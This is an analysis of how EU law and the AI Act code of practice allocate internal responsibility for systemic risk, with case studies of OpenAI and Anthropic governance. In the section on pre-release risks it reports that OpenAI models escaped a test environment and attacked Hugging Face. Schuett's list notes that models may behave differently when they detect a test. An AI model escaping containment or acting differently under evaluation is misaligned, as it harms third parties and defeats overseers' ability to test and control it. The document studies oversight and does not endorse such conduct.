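Services scored well on Article 41 but much worse on the rest of the law. Nineteen of the 23 services in KPMG's sample received a negative overall opinion. The worst-performing obligation, which requires platforms to tell people promptly what they decided about reported content and how to challenge the decision, drew negative ratings in 43% of reports. This suggests that companies find it easier to document a compliance function than to comply with the law. It does not prove that compliance officers are powerless, because one failure is enough for a negative overall opinion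 and some opinions depended on open investigations.

Less is known about how much authority compliance officers have at Google, Meta and TikTok. In the first year, EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. According to Holznagel, the auditors of Facebook and TikTok skipped the main duties on assessing and mitigating systemic risk because the Commission was investigating those platforms. He does not list any part of Article 41 among the skipped provisions. The auditors examined the compliance officers' role without judging the risk work those officers were supposed to ensure, as also happened at X a year later.

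Holznagel accepts that X may have complied less than its competitors, but he also credits FTI with a more ambitious audit, so it would be rash to conclude that X's compliance function was weaker than the others. The 2026 reports may help settle this, though platforms had not published all of them by 1 December.

### Two feature launches

Product launches test a compliance officer's authority more than audits do, because delaying a launch costs the company money and the officer has to act before the harm occurs. The duty to assess high-risk features before launch now extends to ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

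Platforms were slow to work out which launches the duty covers. Albert found that in at least three first-round audits, those of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, the auditor recommended clearer internal policies on when a new feature needs its own assessment. The auditors did not name any feature that the company should have assessed. A year later, KPMG still found that platforms could improve how they assessed new products.

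The best-known example of a launch that went wrong is TikTok Lite, a smaller version of the app that TikTok released in France and Spain in April 2024. It included a programme that rewarded users for watching and liking videos. The Commission opened proceedings within weeks, and TikTok suspended the rewards. In August, TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw them permanently from the EU. Albert cites the withdrawal as an example of what can happen when a platform overlooks the assessment it must do before a launch.

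The programme had already reached users when a regulator stopped it, and there is no public account of what TikTok's compliance officers did. They may have lacked information because nobody told them about the programme until it was live. They may have known about it and wrongly judged that it needed no assessment. Or they may have asked for an assessment and been overruled, and only this would be direct evidence that they lacked authority. The Commission closed the case by accepting TikTok's commitments, so it never had to establish which of these happened. KPMG's audit could not establish it either, because the pre-launch duty was in one of the provisions KPMG had skipped.

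The second case involves Grok, the chatbot built into X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could ask Grok to alter photographs of real people, and many used it to undress people, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports that users generated and spread at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images on X. The Commission opened proceedings in January 2026, and they were still under way in early December.

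BDO's positive ratings for X's compliance function do not cover these events, because its audit period had ended in June 2025. But the ratings became public in late November 2025, at about the time the abuse began. Anyone who took them as a sign that the function could restrain a dangerous feature would soon have had reason to doubt that.

As with TikTok, it is not publicly known whether compliance staff reviewed the image feature before its release or, if they did, whether anyone listened to them. The group's structure may have made their position harder, because staff who raised a warning would probably have had to persuade people at Grok's developer, xAI, as well as the Irish board.

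X's risk assessment for 2026 is a later, less direct clue. Scott and Jahangir found that X acknowledged AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but discussed this mostly as a problem with images made elsewhere and then posted on X. Months after the Grok scandal, the compliance officers responsible for ensuring that X identifies its risks had either accepted that description or failed to change it.

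## What does the AI Act's code of practice expect?

Article 55 of the AI Act does not specify who inside a developer must assess and mitigate systemic risk. A developer could give the whole job to its head of research without breaching the article's wording. It is also unclear what assessing and mitigating these risks means in practice, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

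In Commitment 8 of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, signatories promise to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the organisation, give those people appropriate resources, and promote a healthy risk culture.

The code treats governance as a form of risk mitigation, and the chapter's glossary lists governance measures alongside technical safeguards and security. This reading is sensible, since a safeguard that nobody is responsible for is likely to lapse. But the Act's duty to mitigate risk does not obviously extend to a company's internal structure, and a developer that has not signed the code could argue that the Act leaves that structure to the company.

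### How much legal weight the code has

The European Commission and the AI Board, where the member states are represented, have confirmed that the voluntary code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. The Commission offers developers who sign the code a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than those who prove compliance by other means.

Following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, according to the chapter's stated objectives. The Commission could therefore find that a signatory had set up all the right committees but still failed to deal with a dangerous model. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also stated in its preamble that developers must assess and mitigate systemic risks even where the code contains no specific measure.

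The rules may also change fairly soon. The third draft described the code as a possible interim measure until the EU adopts a formal technical standard. In a statement published with the European Commission's final chapter, the chairs who led the drafting recommended regular reviews, for example every two years.

Measure 8.1, the first part of Commitment 8, requires signatories to define responsibilities clearly, then lists detailed conditions. A signatory that meets all the conditions is presumed to have fulfilled the Measure. One that does not can still try to persuade the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these developers, that its own arrangement is clear enough. A signatory without a chief risk officer is therefore not automatically in breach of the code, let alone of the Act.

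### Four responsibilities

Measure 8.1 divides the work into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Signatories spread these responsibilities across five levels of the organisation:

- the management body in its supervisory function, or another suitable independent body;
- the management body in its executive function;
- operational teams;
- internal assurance providers, such as an internal audit department, "if available";
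- external assurance providers, such as outside auditors, also "if available".

The conditions for the presumption are more specific about who should do what. They also include lighter rules for small and medium-sized companies and for "small mid-caps", which are somewhat larger.

| Responsibility | Who holds it under the presumption | Lighter rule for smaller companies |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of how the company manages systemic risk | A committee of the supervisory function, such as a risk or audit committee, or one or more suitable independent bodies | Mainly one member of the supervisory function |
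| Ownership of the risk | Executives who also run the work that creates it, such as research or product development | No separate rule |
| Support and monitoring | At least one member of the executive function who does not run that work | At least one member of the executive function |
| Assurance that risk management is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with an internal audit function or equivalent, and outside auditors "as appropriate" | The supervisory function periodically makes its own assessment |

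The head of research owns the risks that research creates, and so cannot leave safety to another department. Risk owners also manage the response to serious incidents, and can delegate parts of the job to the managers of particular research areas or products.

The lighter rules depend on the size of the company, but a company with a small staff could still train a model capable of helping with a serious cyberattack. The sentence on monitoring in smaller companies also omits the ban on the person who monitors running research or product development, so on one reading the head of research could monitor their own work. The better reading is probably stricter, because all the conditions apply "as appropriate for the systemic risks" of the company's models. A small developer with a very dangerous model would then struggle to justify letting its head of research do both jobs.

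### The risk officer's position

The executive in charge of support and monitoring is the closest equivalent to the DSA's head of compliance. The code's examples of this role are a chief risk officer and a "Vice President, Safety & Security Framework". The Framework is the document in which a signatory describes how it manages systemic risk.

In some ways this officer is better placed than a platform's head of compliance. The officer belongs to the management body in its executive function, alongside the people who want to release the model. The officer's job also includes conducting risk assessments. An officer who runs the tests sees the raw results directly, whereas a platform's compliance staff often have to ask the product team for them.

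The drawback of this access is that an officer who both conducts the assessments and monitors how the company assesses risk is partly monitoring their own work. The company then depends heavily on its auditors to find out whether the tests were good enough.

The reporting line is a more serious weakness. Measure 8.1 guarantees a route to the supervisory function, or to another independent body, only for assurance. It does not require the monitoring executive to report to the supervisory function. Schuett's version of the three lines model gives the chief risk officer a line to the board's risk committee. The code's presumption includes such a committee but not the officer's line to it. A competent committee would want to hear from the risk officer and could insist on it. If it did not, an officer whose warning the chief executive rejected would have no right under the code to take the matter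 further inside the company.

### Who decides on a release

The strongest restraint on releasing a model is Measure 4.2, under which signatories may develop, release or use a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Article 41 of the DSA contains no comparable condition.

To decide whether a model's risk is acceptable, a signatory first defines measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what the model can do. It then tests the model against these tiers and adds a safety margin, because tests may understate the model's abilities and safeguards may fail. If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory has to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again.

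But Measure 4.2 does not specify who makes the determination. Suppose test results put a new model just below the tier at which it could help an amateur produce a dangerous pathogen. If the risk officer thinks the safety margin is too thin and the head of research thinks it is ample, the code does not settle whose judgement prevails. The company must describe in its Framework how it allocates responsibility, but it could give the final decision to either the risk officer or the chief executive.

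An officer who is overruled still has some leverage. Before releasing a model, a signatory must prepare a Model Report for the AI Office that justifies the conclusion that the risks are acceptable and describes how the company decided to proceed. The AI Office may let the company send the full report up to 15 business days late, but the company must send these two parts without delay. It must also keep track of key decisions in case the AI Office asks about them.

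The code does not expressly require the company to record a risk officer's objection. But an account of the decision would be misleading if it left out a serious objection from the executive responsible for monitoring. The officer therefore has a good argument for including the objection, and the other executives have a reason to resolve the disagreement before the AI Office reads about it.

### Staff, money and computing power

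Under Measure 8.2, the management body oversees the allocation of resources to everyone with a responsibility for systemic risk. These resources include staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power.

A test run with too little computing power can make a dangerous model look safe. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explained that evaluators need computing power for long test runs, several runs in parallel, and repeats. Evaluators also need time to inspect the results, since software bugs and refusals to answer can artificially lower a model's score. A risk officer without a separate computing budget has to ask for a share of the research team's, and is most likely to be refused when a release is close and the tests matter most.

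Measure 8.2 requires resources "appropriate for the systemic risks" but sets no amount. The second draft had suggested figures, but only as potential performance indicators. For tests covering the most severe risks, engineering time spent drawing out a model's full abilities was to reach 75% of the time spent on the company's largest non-safety project. Larger companies were also to devote 10% of their research hours to exploratory safety research. By March 2025, the drafters had dropped all such indicators from the code.

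Companies still have to disclose some of this in the Model Report, which must describe the access and other resources that the internal testing team received. The AI Office can use these descriptions to compare companies, and a risk officer can tell the management body that the regulator will see if the budget is inadequate.

### Risk culture

Under Measure 8.3, signatories should promote a healthy risk culture. The Measure lists seven indicators as examples, so a company may lack any one of them without being in breach. Several concern leaders' behaviour, such as whether they explain the Framework to staff, allow people to challenge decisions about risk, and set incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. Others concern whether employees say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, whether they use the internal reporting channels, and whether the company reminds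 them each year of its whistleblower policy.

The survey is particularly useful because it can give directors evidence that has not passed through the executives. An employee may also be more candid in an anonymous survey than in an interview arranged by the company.

The last indicator is that the company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, legal action, negative evaluations and a hostile work environment, so the indicator is much broader than Article 41's protection against removal. However, it only covers information given to "competent authorities". A risk officer demoted for warning their own chief executive would have to rely on the vaguer indicators about open challenge and the independence of risk staff.

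### How loose is the wording?

Nearly every part of Commitment 8 contains a qualifier, such as "appropriate". The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, which is stricter than the ordinary meaning. The chapter's recitals also direct readers to interpret every measure in light of that purpose. A company therefore could not defend a superficial audit by calling it appropriate to its budget.

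The code does not separately define "suitable", a word that matters most in the phrase "another suitable independent body (such as a council or board)". Its glossary defines "independent external" strictly, excluding anyone who depends financially on the company, but that definition applies to outsiders such as the experts who test models. It is therefore unclear whether an advisory council whose members the chief executive chooses and pays would count as independent. Given the purpose of oversight, the body should at least be independent of the executives it oversees.

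Even an independent council may be unable to do much with a warning, because it may have no power to replace the chief executive if it sits outside the management body. The option does make sense for companies with unusual structures. For example, when Schuett examined AI developers' governance, Anthropic had a separate trust that could elect and remove some of its directors. A body like that has real influence over the company, but the code's wording would also allow a much weaker one.

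Measure 8.1 also seems inconsistent about internal assurance. It makes internal assurance one of the four responsibilities but mentions internal assurance providers only "if available". The two passages are compatible if a company must have someone check its risk management but need not create a department to do it. In 2022, Schuett found that the big technology companies all seemed to have internal audit functions, while medium-sized AI research labs usually did not. The qualifier therefore meant that these labs did not have to create one. A larger developer without internal audit or an equivalent would still lose the benefit of the presumption.

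Commitment 8 also has no rule on who appoints or removes the risk officer or the head of audit, so the code does not prevent a chief executive from dismissing either of them without consulting the non-executive directors. Article 41, by contrast, requires a platform to get its management body's approval before removing its head of compliance. The code also gives neither officer the power to delay or stop a release.

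### Schuett's proposals and their limits

The structure of Measure 8.1 closely follows the three lines model, which Schuett applied to AI companies in 2022. He made the executives in charge of research or product development ultimately responsible for risk, with operational managers below them in a "cascading responsibility structure", a phrase the code also uses. He advised against dividing ultimate responsibility between several executives, because each would feel less responsible, but the code allows this.

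The drafters were clearly familiar with the same ideas as Schuett, but it is hard to tell how much of the design they took directly from his proposal. The second draft cited the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, whose version of the model Schuett had also used. According to the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of the working group on governance, came from GovAI. Schuett also worked there.

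Schuett (2023) makes the fullest case for the audit role in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. Non-executive directors depend on executives for information, and those executives may tell them only what the directors want to hear. The chief risk officer reports to the board on how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that report.

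Schuett gives several reasons why a board might need such a second opinion on the tests of an AI model:

- The company may never have tested for a particular dangerous ability.
- Results from a laboratory may be a poor guide to how the model behaves once people use it.
- The people who build a model often test it as well, and they have strong incentives to play down bad results.
- Most tests examine only what a model does, which makes them unreliable if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

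Auditors could also check whether a company takes its own safety promises seriously. If a company has promised to pause development when safeguards are inadequate, the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate, because pausing is expensive. Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings, conduct interviews and read documents to find out whether staff are treating compliance as a formality.

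Schuett concedes three limitations. The first is that researchers and executives may find auditors annoying and bureaucratic, and audits can delay a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an internal audit might have added weeks or months by finding flaws in the risk assessment. He considers such a delay good for society and possibly for the company too, since a rushed release can be costly. This is reasonable, but an executive racing a competitor may not accept it, and under the code that executive may be able to dismiss the auditor.

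Senior managers can also capture internal audit. The auditors are formally independent, but managers find informal ways to influence them, and Schuett describes staying independent as a constant struggle. He recommends adding external auditors, though he noted in his earlier paper that they may lack context, that companies may withhold sensitive information from them, and that they usually see the company at only one moment. Internal and external auditors therefore work best together. The code requires external assurance only "as appropriate", so a company whose managers have captured its internal audit may have no external auditor to expose the problem.

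Finally, the benefits depend on who is appointed. Few people have expertise in both auditing and AI, and when Schuett wrote, there was no established method for auditing the developers of the most advanced models. A company could meet the code's conditions by appointing an experienced financial auditor who cannot tell a good test of a model from a bad one.

Schuett did not want to rely on companies' goodwill. He argued that developers should not "grade their own homework" and that regulation might eventually have to require internal audit. He observed that the AI Act contained no such rule but that the code of practice might. The code, which is voluntary, includes internal audit only as one condition of a presumption.

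### What the drafters changed

The first draft set brief requirements. Companies were to assign responsibility and resources for systemic risk among their executives, and to do the same for oversight at board level, for instance by setting up a risk committee. The second draft, of 19 December 2024, was far more detailed. The third followed on 11 March 2025, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). That draft shortened the commitments and removed the performance indicators, which had contained most of the detail on governance. Some of that detail returned in the final text in a different form.

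| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk officer | Larger companies appoint a chief risk officer or equivalent, with a well-staffed risk function | At least one executive monitors risk and may not run research or product development |
| Internal audit | At larger companies, reports directly to the directors who oversee risk | Supports the person who provides assurance; an "equivalent" is acceptable |
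| Information for those directors | At least everything the company documents for the AI Office | Access to information, as appropriate for the risks |
| Review of the Framework | At least every six months, with a report to the supervisory function | At least every 12 months, with no named recipient |
| Release decisions | The Framework describes how decisions reach the management body | The Model Report describes how the company made the decision |

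The loss of the information rule is significant because it leaves directors dependent on executives for information, a dependence that Schuett wanted internal audit to reduce. Under the second draft's indicator, directors would have seen at least as much as the regulator could request. The final text lets the company judge how much information they need. It also drops the reference to the management body from the rules on release decisions, which makes it easier for executives to settle a disagreement among themselves.

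However, the table makes the second draft look somewhat stronger than it was. The draft labelled its rules on the risk officer, internal audit and directors' information "potential" indicators of compliance. The final versions of the risk officer and internal audit rules are conditions for the presumption, so companies have a legal incentive to meet them.

The second draft distinguished between core business and risk monitoring, but did not expressly prevent a chief risk officer from also running research. The final text does, at least for larger companies. This is probably the most valuable change in the later drafts for a risk officer, because someone who also has to deliver the next model will find it hard to argue for delaying it.

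The drafters gave only general reasons for their changes. In the second draft, they said they had adapted the language to different organisational structures in response to feedback. In their statement on the final version, the chairs mention "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but do not connect either to Commitment 8.

Protection against retaliation is weaker in the final text than in the third draft. In the draft, signatories made a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who told the AI Office about systemic risks. In the final text, that promise is one of seven examples of a healthy risk culture. EU whistleblower law still applies, as the chapter's recitals acknowledge, but a risk officer cannot cite a separate commitment signed by the company.

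## Who is responsible for systemic risk inside AI developers?

The code of practice sets out four responsibilities for systemic risk, as the AI Act defines it, but each developer chooses who holds them. The choice matters most when a model is ready for release and people inside the company disagree about whether it is safe. At OpenAI, executives make the decision with advice from safety specialists, while at Anthropic the risk officer shares the decision with the chief executive.

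### Who has signed the code

In September 2026, the European Commission's list of signatories had 21 names, including large developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as IBM, Cohere and smaller European developers such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. According to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), xAI announced its decision on 31 July 2025, two days before the legal duties took effect.

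Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. The Commission's current list is shorter, with no explanation.

Meta refused to sign. It argued that the code restricts innovation and that Europe is taking the wrong approach to AI. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list either.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Safety and Security chapter is optional for signatories that neither build nor intend to build a model with systemic risk, so being on the list of signatories does not prove that a company accepted it. A small developer may have signed only the chapters on transparency and copyright. OpenAI clearly accepted the Safety and Security chapter, since it has published a summary of the Framework that the chapter requires.

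### An outside comparison

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, compared eight developers' governance with the code, measure by measure. It worked mainly from the companies' own policies, so its findings concern what they had promised and not how they behaved. The comparison is descriptive and awards no scores, but the results are easy to count:

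- Five of the eight had published a safety policy. The institute found none from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai.
- Three of those five (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) identified a body that oversees risk management.
- The same three identified a person or group that monitors it.
- None of the five described a head of internal audit, or an equivalent, who reports to the board on systemic risk.

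The table combines the institute's findings with later documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The other three rows describe policies from 2025 or earlier.

| Developer | Ownership and release decisions | Support and monitoring | Oversight | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company leadership decides; senior specialists are responsible for areas such as cyber and biological risk | Safety Advisory Group; head of safety | The board's Safety and Security Committee | Outside audits of security controls |
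| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide together | Responsible Scaling Officer | Board of directors and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Yearly outside review of procedure; outside review of some risk reports |
| Google DeepMind | Company councils approve the response when a model reaches a warning threshold | AGI Safety Council | The same councils | Auditing appears only as an example of a safeguard |
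| xAI | Designated risk owners; no defined procedure for release decisions | No body identified | No body identified | No audit function mentioned |
| Meta (not a signatory) | A leadership team with unspecified members | Unclear | The same leadership team | No audit function mentioned |

xAI's row is the most surprising, because the company had signed the chapter three weeks before the date of the policy that the institute examined. That policy did assign owners to risks. It also stated that a model's expected benefits may outweigh a risk revealed by a particular test, so a bad result would not necessarily stop a release. An owner who wanted to proceed could rely on that sentence, and the policy identified nobody whose job was to disagree.

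Google DeepMind had more structure, but its councils are hard to assess. The institute took their roles from an earlier version of the company's policy, although a newer one had come out in September 2025. The same councils appear under both approval and oversight. If executives sit on them, they may be reviewing their own decisions or those of close colleagues. Such a council would probably not qualify as a "suitable independent body" under the code.

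The comparison leaves out Microsoft, Mistral AI and Amazon, although all three have signed the code. Schuett found that the big technology companies seemed to have internal audit functions in 2022, which may give Microsoft, Google and Amazon an advantage in assurance. But an audit department that checks accounts and data centres may have no one who can judge a test of whether a model can help build a weapon.

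### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI has two overlapping policies. The older one is the *Preparedness Framework*, whose April 2025 version sets out who makes decisions about the most severe risks. The newer one, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is the public summary of OpenAI's Framework under the EU code and also serves as its framework under Californian law. When OpenAI published the newer policy in May 2026, it described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

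At OpenAI, a release decision passes through three bodies. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee then oversees the decision and, according to the Future of Life Institute, can reverse it or order a different action.

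According to the institute, the release of GPT-5 in 2025 followed this route. Staff compiled the test results into a report for the advisory group, which concluded that one version of the model had reached the "High" threshold. The company's policy allows the release of such a model only if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. The preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, then described the safeguards in a second report, and outside testers tried to break them.

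If the advisory group had found those safeguards inadequate but the leadership wanted to release the model anyway, the group could not have blocked the release. It would have needed the board committee to step in, which the committee could do only if it learned of the disagreement in time. The committee receives information about the process and the decisions, which should include a rejected recommendation. It can reverse the leadership's decisions, which is a stronger power than any the code expressly gives a board committee.

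If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, the *Frontier Governance Framework* also requires OpenAI to add enough safeguards before releasing the model. The company writes down why it considers the risk acceptable, drawing on recommendations from the advisory group and external experts, "as available and appropriate". That qualifier probably applies only to the external experts, but a company under time pressure could read it as covering the advisory group too.

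Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, is the closest the company has to a single risk officer. In August 2026, a spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement all report to her (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Constantin noted that OpenAI had not previously named the executive in charge of this work.

The spokesperson described the reporting line only as far as Jain, and did not say whether she reports to the chief executive or has direct access to the board committee, or who can dismiss her. If the chief executive alone could remove her, she would have less protection than a platform's head of compliance has under the DSA. The committee's power to reverse a decision would still help her if she had access to the committee.

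### Risks that arise before release

Power over a model's release is of limited use if the model causes harm during testing. In 2026, before anyone had decided to release them, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

OpenAI responded by tightening the controls on its research systems and pausing its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also began to prepare a new version of the *Preparedness Framework*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

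Under OpenAI's April 2025 policy, the "Critical" threshold triggers safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had become the company's first model to meet that threshold, for its ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws. A risk officer could use this rule to demand changes to training long before release.

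The pause shows that OpenAI will stop expensive work when it sees a serious danger. It is weaker evidence about safety staff's authority, because the leadership could have ordered it on their advice or on its own initiative after an embarrassing attack on another company.

### How Anthropic decides

Anthropic's risk officer is called the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already covered, it also analyses that model separately.

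The company's specialists draft each risk report and collect criticism from colleagues. The report and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who together make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or release models. They then share the decision, the report and the criticism with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the directors.

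The officer's other duties include reviewing major contracts, checking whether the policy has enough resources, interpreting its terms and handling reports that staff have broken it. The officer's position is much stronger than that of a platform's head of compliance under the DSA.

The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the two decision-makers. Presumably both must agree, because the officer's listed duties include approving development and release decisions. The officer would then have a veto. But the policy's governance section has no rule on who appoints or removes the officer, or on whom the officer reports to. If the chief executive alone can replace the officer, the chief executive could get around a veto by appointing someone willing to sign.

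A second difficulty is that the officer both approves releases and oversees whether the company follows its policy, and so partly monitors their own decisions. Anthropic has anticipated one version of this problem. Staff can take a suspected breach to at least one executive who does not report to the officer, and a complaint about the officer's own conduct must reach a board member.

The code's condition that the monitoring executive be separate from research may be harder to meet. In 2024, Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. Someone with both titles would probably not qualify. A co-founder may find it easier than a hired officer to contradict the chief executive, but also has more at stake when a model is late.

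### What changed in Anthropic's policy

When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it changed the question its risk officer has to answer. The previous version committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if its competitors don't.

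The company justifies the change by arguing that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones may set the pace. This has some merit, since a pause by one company does not remove the danger from its rivals' models. But the change weakens the position of the risk officer, who under the old policy could refuse a release because a promised safeguard was missing. Now the officer may have to persuade colleagues, who can point to what competitors are doing, that a model's benefits do not justify its risks.

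The policy provides a check on that argument. If the comparison with competitors plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the risk report. Otherwise, they only receive it. The policy does not specify who decides whether the comparison played a major role, and the people best placed to judge are the chief executive and the officer who approved the report.

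The board also seems to hear about ordinary decisions later than it used to. The Future of Life Institute describes the 2025 policy as sending decisions to the board and the Trust before the company moved forward. Under the current text, the two executives share their decision "promptly" after approving the report. A director who objects could then have to ask the company to reverse a decision it has already begun to carry out.

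The Trust has gained some powers in return. Since April 2026 it has been able to request an external review of a risk report, and it must approve the company's choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026). The company must also brief it regularly. The board must approve changes to the policy, in consultation with the Trust, so the chief executive cannot override a risk officer's objections by changing the rules alone.

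None of this replaces the code's own test of acceptable risk. Anthropic uses separate documents to handle legal requirements that differ from its policy. It has published one of these, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet a Californian law.

### Who can overrule Anthropic's executives

The strongest control over a chief executive is the power to dismiss them, which normally belongs to the board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. Its trustees are meant to be independent and to have no financial interest in the company.

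Just before the offering is completed, Anthropic issues a special share to a company that the founders own. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Anthropic is therefore a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempt such companies from some board independence requirements. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, sits on the board, and Daniela Amodei, the president, chairs it.

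A risk officer with a serious objection could thus take it to directors, most of whom were chosen by the Trust. This is a better audience than a board chosen by the chief executive. But the Trust influences releases only indirectly, by selecting directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He considers the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

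Anthropic's directors have a legal reason to listen to a warning. Because the company is a public benefit corporation, they must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This duty does not give safety priority, so they could weigh an officer's warning and still choose to release a model. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) argued that the company's filing leaves it "wiggle room" and that pressure for profit will test its commitment.

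Neither the risk policy nor the Trust's powers amount to internal audit. The policy provides for regular internal reviews but does not require the reviewers to be independent of the officer who implements it. Nasdaq's rules require listed companies to have an audit committee, but its main job is to oversee financial reporting.

### Disputes at OpenAI

The best-known complaint about resources came from Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. He resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that the company had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

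The company's structure has changed since then. OpenAI announced the board's Safety and Security Committee later that month, and OpenAI (2025) reported that the committee oversees major model releases. If executives ignore a safety leader's warnings, that leader can now approach a specific group of directors. The spending on monitoring in 2026 also suggests that safety work can get a lot of computing power after an incident, though it does not guarantee a share for a research team like Leike's.

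The second dispute concerns OpenAI's preparedness team. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and had moved responsibility for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. According to the report, OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a stock-market listing. Constantin, who relayed the report, concluded that no single team now had a complete picture of the risks.

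OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team and pointed to the research leaders under Jain. Constantin's outlet added the denial to its article and acknowledged that it should have sought OpenAI's comment before publishing. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report. In both accounts, separate leaders are responsible for separate risks, but the accounts differ on whether a preparedness team still exists.

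Under the new arrangement, a biologist who works alongside the researchers may learn about a dangerous result sooner than a colleague in a separate team, but may also find it harder to challenge people they work with every day. Critics have found the same weakness in the three lines model. The arrangement depends heavily on Jain, because she has to combine the specialists' findings and defend them to the leadership. Unlike Leike's resignation, this dispute began with a newspaper report about structure, and it does not show that the specialists lost an argument over a particular model.

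### What outsiders can check

Most of what is known about these arrangements comes from the companies. Anthropic, for example, disclosed in a candid account of its first year under its policy that it had finished one set of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, but outsiders had little means of checking that judgement.

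Anthropic's current policy allows somewhat more scrutiny. About once a year, the company commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer can confirm that the Responsible Scaling Officer approved a report, but does not assess whether the approval was wise. Anthropic also has a certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and presents the certificate as independent validation of its approach. The standard covers the company's management system, so the certificate does not show whether individual decisions were wise either.

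Outside experts must review the substance of an Anthropic risk report only when it covers a model that can automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the public version omits important information. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the first condition "a very high bar". The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, they see a nearly complete report, and they can publish their disagreements. In every other case, a review happens only if Anthropic volunteers for one or the Trust requests it.

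Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI are another check, because many of them may find out if an executive overrules a risk officer. Anthropic promises to show each complete risk report to at least 200 employees, and it does not let non-disparagement clauses stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI staff could read summaries of the Safety Advisory Group's test results and recommendations, subject to confidentiality limits.

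In November 2026, OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which will evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. The protocols cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, dispute resolution and publication. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to accept embedded evaluators too.

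These assessors could detect a model that is more dangerous than the company believes. They may not learn whose view of the model prevailed inside the company, because they assess the technology and not the authority of the people who oversee it. It would help to know how often OpenAI's leadership has rejected a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group and how often Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has refused to approve a release.

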